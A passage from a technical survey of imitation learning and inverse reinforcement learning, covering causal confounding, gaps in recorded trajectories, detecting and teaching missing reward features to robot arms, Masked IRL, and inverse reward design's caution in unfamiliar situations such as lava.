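The driving example fails the test if the tail light affects both the driver's action and her reward, because nothing the drone records blocks that link. In Zhang and colleagues' numerical version, the traffic Z and the light L are each 0 or 1, and L equals Z half the time, whatever Z is. Accelerating earns 1 when the two are equal and 0 when they differ, and holding back earns the reverse. The driver sees both variables and always earns 1. In the record, she accelerates half the time for either value of Z. A learner that copies this earns 0.5 on average, as does every other policy based on Z alone. The blood-pressure example fails for the same reason, since blood pressure affects both the choice of treatment and how well it works.

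A learner can match the driver's average reward without seeing the light if the light affects her reward only through her action. Suppose the reward is 1 for accelerating when the gap is large or holding back when it is small, and 0 otherwise. The driver pays attention only to the light, accelerating when it is off and holding back when it is on. The light is on 30% of the time when the gap is large and 80% of the time when it is small, so she earns 0.7 on average with a large gap and 0.8 with a small one. A learner that sees only the gap earns the same averages by accelerating 70% of the time when the gap is large and 20% of the time when it is small.

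### More data can make the copy worse

Giving the learner every recorded variable can make an otherwise successful imitation fail. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the record also included whether a car in the left lane braked. That car reacted to the same tail light and to the weather, which nobody recorded and which also affected the driver's reward.

If the left car brakes while the tail light is off, bad weather is a likely explanation. So when the left car brakes, the light is correlated with the weather, and so is the driver's action, because she responds to the light. A learner that copies her average behaviour in those cases cannot reproduce this correlation. The diagram shows that it should use only the speed of the car in front. In a simulation, the gap between the learner's and the driver's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the learner did this and 0.2937 when it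 also used the left car's braking.

A learner that fails the test may still have an option if the record contains a surrogate, an outcome through which the action's entire effect on the reward passes. If the learner can also work out from the record how each action affects the surrogate, it can look for a policy that produces the surrogate as often as the demonstrator did. For example, suppose the surrogate is a safe gap, which the driver keeps 80% of the time. If always accelerating would keep it 50% of the time and always holding back 90%, the learner should accelerate in 25% of cases, since 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90% = 80%. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's reward distributions was 0.0634 with this approach and 0.1900 with plain copying.

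### From copying to inferring a reward

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this analysis from behavioural cloning to inverse reinforcement learning, including adversarial imitation and Syed and Schapire's game between a learner and an adversary. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) explain the reason for this extension in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*. A learner that knows something about the reward's form may be able to outperform the demonstrator instead of only matching her.

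Hidden variables can affect many decisions in a long task, which makes it much more complicated than a single choice. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) apply a version of the test for sequences of decisions. Checking a thousand-step task directly is impractical, so they check a short stretch and reuse the answer throughout. This is valid if hidden influences last only a few steps and the causal structure stays the same over time.

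In the main example, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in a hidden wind. The expert senses which way its body is facing. The learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs, so during the demonstrations the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns partly because of the wind. Based on the diagram, the causal learner ignores the compass.

| Task | Expert | Inverse soft-Q learning, compass or similar sensor ignored | Inverse soft-Q learning, all sensors |
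|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 33.8% | 19.1% | 2.4% |

The figures are the shares of runs that reached the goal after the hidden conditions changed. Before the change, the two versions of each method performed about equally well, and the version with all the sensors sometimes did better. A designer who tests a robot only under the demonstration conditions would therefore have no warning.

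The experiments show how much damage a misleading sensor can do, but the researchers built the environments around such a sensor and gave the learner the correct diagram. The theory also does not fully explain the good results on these tasks, because the robot's hidden orientation violates the exact condition for imitation and the guarantee no longer applies.

The main practical weakness of this approach is that it requires a causal diagram. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* that the causal structure may not be available. Benac and colleagues' method needs no diagram, but it assumes that the experts were nearly optimal, and it produces a measure of missing information rather than a policy. A hospital may find one of these easier to defend, but it cannot establish from its treatment records alone either that the diagram is correct or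 that the experts were nearly optimal.

Some disturbances are hidden from the demonstrator as well. An unexpected gust of wind, for example, may push both her hand and the cup. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats this noise separately from what the demonstrator saw. It uses the earlier part of each trajectory as an instrument, a source of variation in the current state that is unrelated to the current noise. The method did better than earlier causal methods in tests that included simulated robots.

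### Gaps in the recording

When a taxi's GPS loses its signal for part of a trip, some states and actions are missing from the log, but the learner's model may still include everything the driver responded to. This is an easier problem than an unrecorded observation, because the log shows where the driver was before and after the gap, and the learner can infer the routes she might have taken between those points.

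The simplest solution is to discard the gaps and learn only from the connected stretches, but this wastes information, because the place where the signal returns is evidence about the route. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) uses the gaps by calculating the probability that a driver with a given reward would get from the last recorded state u to the next recorded state v. If two unseen routes lead from u to v and she would take them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the gap contributes a probability of 0.5.

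To avoid listing every route, Mai and colleagues write p(s) for the probability of reaching s from u, set p(u) = 1, and solve

p(s) = Σ_{s′,a} T(s | s′, a) π(a | s′) p(s′) for every other state s.

These equations are linear, and one system can handle all the gaps in trips to the same destination, so the number of systems does not grow with the number of gaps. The learner then picks the reward weights that maximize the joint probability of the recorded parts and the gaps.

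The test of the new method used 1,832 taxi trips over a network of 7,288 road links, with one continuous stretch deleted from each trip. When each link had less than a 40% chance of deletion, all the methods did about equally well, so the remaining connected stretches contained enough information. At chances of up to 90%, the new method recovered clearly better rewards than discarding the gaps. An older approach that repeatedly estimates the missing routes and refits the reward did worse than discarding the gaps, because it considered only short routes and the gaps had become long.

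The deletions were random, which favours all of these methods. Real signals tend to fail in particular places, such as tunnels, so a gap can be evidence of the route. The equations don't use that evidence unless the designer adds a model of where the signal fails.

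## Detecting a missing feature and supplying it

A learner with a missing reward feature still returns a reward, even if none of its hypotheses is right. To detect the problem, it needs a measure of how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did.

### Confidence from the quality of the fit

Bobu and colleagues (2020) have a robot arm infer the rationality parameter β together with the reward weights θ, rather than fixing β in advance. A high β fits best when some weights explain a demonstration well, since the person then appears to have chosen carefully, but if no weights explain it, she appears to have moved at random and a low β fits best. The inferred β therefore measures the robot's confidence in its list of features.

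The robot starts with a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of weights and β. After a demonstration τ, it updates them by

b′(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) × exp(βθ·φ(τ)) / Σ exp(βθ·φ(τ′)),

where the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen. Only the product βθ affects behaviour, so the weights θ must have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, the robot could explain a poor fit equally well by a low β or by tiny weights.

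A low β also limits what the robot learns. Suppose one set of weights gives the demonstrated path a reward 2 higher than the only alternative, and another set gives it a reward 2 lower. At β = 1, the demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the first set by 7.4. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by only 1.02, so the robot's beliefs about the weights hardly change. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or carry on with its earlier beliefs.

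### Four tests with twelve demonstrations each

Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand. The arm carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model had three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers used 19 sets of weights, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories for the sum.

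| Instruction to participants | Feature in the model? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Usually high confidence in the laptop feature | Fairly high confidence in the laptop feature |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights | Even more clearly low |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Low for some, high confidence in the laptop feature for others | Low, with a slight preference for the laptop feature |
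| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Fairly high confidence in the table feature |

The first two rows show the results the method should produce. In the first row, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the most probable β for the whole group to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration.

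The last row is a false alarm. The model measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every step, so the best trajectory drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which the robot interpreted as carelessness. The robot had a complete list of features but a wrong model of how people act on them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this error from a missing feature.

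A robot cannot reliably tell from a low β whether a feature is missing or the person is careless. Suppose a demonstrator dislikes height, with a weight of −2, but is careless, with a β of 0.1. If each choice is between a high and a low path, she goes low 55% of the time, and a robot that fixes the weight's length at 1 infers a β of 0.2. A careful demonstrator who is indifferent to height, but avoids something that is slightly more common on high paths, could also go low 55% of the time. More demonstrations would make the robot's estimate of β more precise, but the robot still couldn't tell which person it was watching. A robot that asks for a new feature whenever β is low will therefore sometimes ask when the person only needs to demonstrate again.

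In the third row, the robot made the opposite error. From the new starting position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot attributed them to the wrong feature with high confidence. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their bodies, and their demonstrations kept the overall confidence low.

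This worked only because the two distances did not always change together. In the earlier example, where height and closeness to the person always went together, a robot with only the height feature would infer a β of 2, just as it would if the demonstrator cared about height. No threshold on β can detect this error. The person has to give a demonstration in which the two features vary separately, but a confident robot has no reason to ask for one.

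A richer reward model makes a missing feature harder to detect because it is more likely to contain some reward that explains any one demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that with such a model, only a large and varied set of demonstrations would show that a feature is missing.

### Judging a push by its wasted effort

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it while it moves. The robot then has to decide almost immediately what to learn from the push, and a full calculation over weights and β takes too long. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues introduced a faster test based on how much effort the person puts into the push.

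In the earlier example, the person who pushed the arm away from herself also moved it closer to the table. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down with much less force. The extra force suggests she wanted something else.

Let u be the list of torques that her push applied to the joints, and u* the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The 2020 version of the model makes the probability of her push proportional to

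β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of torques and λ sets how much people mind effort. The most likely β is the one at which the derivative of the logarithm is zero:

k/(2β) − λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) = 0, so β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

With seven joints and λ = 1, a push with ‖u‖² = 10 gives β = 3.5 if the smallest equivalent push has ‖u*‖² = 9, but β = 0.44 if ‖u*‖² = 2.

To interpret these numbers, the researchers took the single pushes they had already collected from 12 people and calculated β with and without the targeted feature in the model. β was close to 0 without the feature and significantly higher with it, though the higher values varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others. The robot can use these two distributions to estimate how likely its features are to explain a new push.

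It then updates its weights by

new θ = old θ + α × w × (change in the features caused by the push),

where α is the learning rate and w, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the known features explain the push. The standard rule always uses w = 1. If that rule would change the height weight by 0.5, the new one changes it by 0.45 when w = 0.9 and by 0.05 when w = 0.1.

### The user study

Another 12 people tried both rules on the real arm. In two tasks, the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model contained the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the correct trajectory beforehand so everyone taught the same preference.

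When the feature was missing, the new, more cautious rule brought the robot's movement significantly closer to the correct one (p = 0.001). The weights also fluctuated less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the model contained the feature, the standard rule already worked, and the two rules did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.1584).

In a survey, participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). They did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). These results make sense because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle avoids learning something false about height but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

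The study is good evidence that the test prevents mistaken learning with simple features. However, the test was calibrated on labelled pushes, including pushes aimed at the same two features. A designer who has not thought of a feature cannot collect labelled pushes for it, and a threshold that suits one kind of push may not suit another.

### Building features from demonstrations

An early way to supply a missing feature was to construct it automatically from the demonstrations. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a list of simple components and combines them with logical "and". For example, "near the laptop" and "cup tilted" can be combined into a feature that is active only when both are true. The reward can then penalise tilting the cup near the laptop without penalising it elsewhere.

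In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues note that combining components this way worked well in decision processes with discrete states but does not suit continuous ones. It also requires a designer to supply the components, and the reward must be one that their combinations can express. If none of the components depends on the distance to the person, combining them is not guaranteed to capture it. A 2007 method by Ratliff and colleagues used regression trees to build features that separate expert behaviour from other behaviour. It could handle larger state spaces, but it still needed a good set of base features and did poorly with demonstrations from non-experts.

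A neural network can learn a reward directly from the raw state, such as the coordinates of every joint and object, instead of from a list of features. Height, closeness and many other quantities are functions of these coordinates, so the network can in principle represent any of them. The designer no longer has to think of each feature, but the network now has to learn from the demonstrations both which quantities matter and how much.

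A few demonstrations rarely contain enough information to identify the missing feature. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop may also keep it upright and follow a curved path. From this demonstration, a network can learn a preference for staying away from the laptop, keeping the cup upright or moving in a curve. All three preferences fit the demonstration, but they predict different behaviour when the laptop moves.

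### Showing where a feature is strong and where it is weak

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) proposes asking the person to teach the missing feature separately from the reward. She guides the arm from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, and the recorded path is called a feature trace. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She gives several traces, in different directions and from different heights.

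Such a trace contains far more information than its two end states alone. The feature should fall steadily along the path, so each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one. A trace of 31 states gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650, without the person having to assign a number to any state.

The feature φ is a neural network that takes the raw state as input. For two states s and s′, the learner models the probability that s has the higher feature value as

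P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))].

Training then minimises

L = −Σ_ordered ln P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ_equal [ln P(s ≻ s′) + ln P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum covers the ordered pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the earlier state's value is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. This sum orders the states within each trace but does not put different traces on the same scale. The values in one trace could run from 10 down to 5 and those in another from 3 down to 0 without violating any ordering.

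The second sum fixes this by pairing the start of each trace with the starts of the others, and likewise for the ends. A pair contributes least when its two values are equal, at 1.39 before multiplication by λ, compared with 1.63 when they differ by 1. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, so the researchers gave them extra weight in training to keep the ordered pairs from dominating. If a feature is hard to show from maximum to minimum, the person can also state that a trace starts or ends partway.

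The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then reuses the push it could not explain to update that weight. The procedure begins with a low β, continues with feature traces, and ends with an ordinary reward update.

### Feature traces compared with demonstrations

The researchers themselves first taught six features on a real arm. They compared the learned values with the true ones in 10,000 states, many far from any trace. The features for distance to the table and to the laptop worked well after only four traces. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. The network learned this feature's general shape but missed the finer structure.

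They then compared the method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning using a neural-network reward. In each of three tasks, the true reward gave equal weight to one known feature and one missing feature, and no weight to keeping the cup upright. The missing feature was the distance to the laptop, the distance to the table, or closeness to the person, weighted more heavily in front of her than beside her. The method received up to ten feature traces and some pushes, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning received up to ten demonstrations, which contained more recorded states, and also had access to the known features.

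The reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the one learned from demonstrations at every amount of data, and the movements it produced earned significantly more true reward. It also improved steadily with more traces, while the latter showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received.

The results support teaching a feature directly when the person knows what is missing. They are weaker evidence against learning rewards from raw state in general, because ten demonstrations are very few for a neural network. Bobu and colleagues accept that the network's sensitivity to the choice of demonstrations might disappear with more data, but people would have to provide those extra demonstrations.

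### What non-experts managed to teach

Twelve people who did not know the method also taught three of the features. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. After an instruction video and a practice round, each gave ten traces per feature. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the researchers' than to an untrained network's. The difference between participants and researchers was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964), but with so few people this does not show that the two groups taught equally well.

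When only one feature was missing, a reward that used a participant's feature was still significantly more accurate than one learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The researchers supplied the pushes that set the feature's weight, so this result is evidence about the quality of the feature, not about whether a non-expert could teach the whole reward.

The 2022 paper extends the method to rewards with no known features. The person teaches each feature in turn, then gives one to three demonstrations of how to trade them off. With features taught by the researchers, the extended method did about as well as learning from raw state when the reward depended only on the distance to the table, and better when the reward combined two or three features.

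With features taught by non-experts, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of judging distances in a simulator, and note that the competing method had only expert data from the real arm. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The contrast with the earlier result also makes sense because a reward built entirely from imprecise features has no accurate features to compensate for their errors.

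All the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. In a home, the person would first have to work out what bothered her about the robot's movement. She might know that it makes her uncomfortable but not know how to guide the arm from most to least comfortable. Bobu and colleagues say features such as comfort may be too abstract to teach with traces, and they expect abrupt limits to be cumbersome to teach too.

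### The inputs matter too

Even with feature traces, the network can learn spurious correlations in the raw state. The arm's full state in these experiments had 97 numbers: seven joint angles, 27 coordinates of joints and objects, and 63 entries for the joints' orientations. Many are redundant, since the angles determine the positions and orientations of all the joints. When the cup moves away from the laptop, several joints move with it, and a network trained on a few traces may respond to a joint instead of the distance between the cup and the laptop.

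The researchers reduced the state to 36 numbers, but the network still learned some features noticeably worse unless it was trained on positions alone or orientations alone. They tried choosing between the two automatically by training on half the traces and testing on the other half. This picked the right group in about 85% of experiments and made learning worse in the rest. For the feature with two objects, restricting the input to nine relevant coordinates recovered the fine structure that the network had missed.

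Choosing the inputs is therefore a milder version of choosing the features. Too many inputs let the learner attach the reward to something that only happens to correlate with what the person wants, and too few can make the relevant feature impossible to express.

### Relevant variables from an instruction

*Masked IRL* (November 2025) uses language to choose which state variables the reward should depend on. The person gives demonstrations and an instruction such as "keep the cup away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks each state variable as relevant or irrelevant, which produces the mask. The reward network still receives every variable, but training penalises it if its output changes when the irrelevant variables change.

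One simple way to write such an objective is

loss = (misfit to the demonstrations) + λ × average of |r(s) − r(s̃)|,

where s̃ is the state s with its irrelevant variables altered. When height and closeness to the person always coincide, for example, marking height as irrelevant makes weights of 0 for height and −2 for closeness the cheapest of all the pairs that fit. The instruction thus supplies information that no number of demonstrations on the same table could provide.

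With masks from a language model, the method had 44.8% lower regret than the baseline and needed up to 4.7 times less data. These gains depend on the instruction being clear enough to produce a good mask. "Be careful", for example, could refer to the laptop, the person or the tilt of the cup. The method has the language model use the demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions, which raised the masks' F1 score from 0.67 to 0.78. F1 combines the share of marked variables that are relevant with the share of relevant variables that are marked. If the two shares were equal, the language model would still miss 22% of the relevant variables after clarification, down from 33%.

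Such errors explain why deleting the supposedly irrelevant variables from the input worked less well. Deletion is harmless if the mask is perfect, but if the language model wrongly marks closeness to the person as irrelevant, deletion makes closeness a missing feature, and no later demonstration can restore it.

A penalty, unlike deletion, lets the learner give weight to a masked feature when the demonstrations support it. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two paths that differ only in closeness. With a true weight of −2, she takes the distant path 88% of the time. After deletion, the learner gives closeness a weight of 0. If it instead minimizes the objective above, with the average negative log-likelihood per choice as the misfit and λ = 0.1, the weight is −1.27, which has the correct sign but understates her preference. If λ exceeds 0.38, the weight is 0, as it is after deletion.

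The demonstrations can correct a mask only where they contain evidence against it. If height and closeness always coincide and the mask wrongly excludes closeness, the learner puts all the weight on height and still fits the demonstrations perfectly. A mask also cannot recover anything the state leaves out. An instruction to be gentle with fragile cups does not help if no variable distinguishes a fragile cup from a sturdy one.

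### Caution in unfamiliar situations

All these repairs require someone to provide more information. A robot that meets a new situation on its own has to decide how much to trust the reward it already has. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by treating a designer's reward as evidence of what she wants only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

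In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain only these kinds of ground, and it produces the behaviour she wants. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that optimises the reward as written will cross the lava if that is the shortest route.

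The method instead assumes that the designer tends to choose rewards that work well on her test maps. For a stated reward r̃ and true weights θ,

P(r̃ | θ) ∝ exp(β × θ·μ(r̃)),

where μ(r̃) holds the feature expectations of the behaviour that r̃ produces on those maps. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights. No behaviour on the test maps touches lava, so the lava entry of μ is zero for every reward she could have written. The lava weight drops out of the formula, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Her silence about lava is no evidence that lava is safe.

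Uncertainty about the reward for lava does not by itself make the robot avoid lava. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and the robot can take a six-step route with two steps on lava or a ten-step detour. It considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for each step on lava equally likely.

| Route | Reward if lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
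| Across the lava | −26 | −6 | +14 | −6 | −26 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the lava, just as the literal robot does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which favours routes that do well even under the worst plausible reward. A robot that plans this way takes the detour, but it would also take four extra steps to walk around a harmless new carpet, because it has no evidence that distinguishes the carpet from lava.

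The method still requires a reward model that can represent the difference between lava and familiar ground. An unusual colour or temperature reading is enough, even without a specific feature for lava, as long as the robot's model allows the true reward to depend on that reading. But if the only features are dirt, grass and distance to the target, and the robot's sensors classify lava as dirt, the robot applies the well-tested weight for dirt and crosses the lava without treating it as risky. Bobu and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that inverse reward design assumes the true objective is among those the robot considers.
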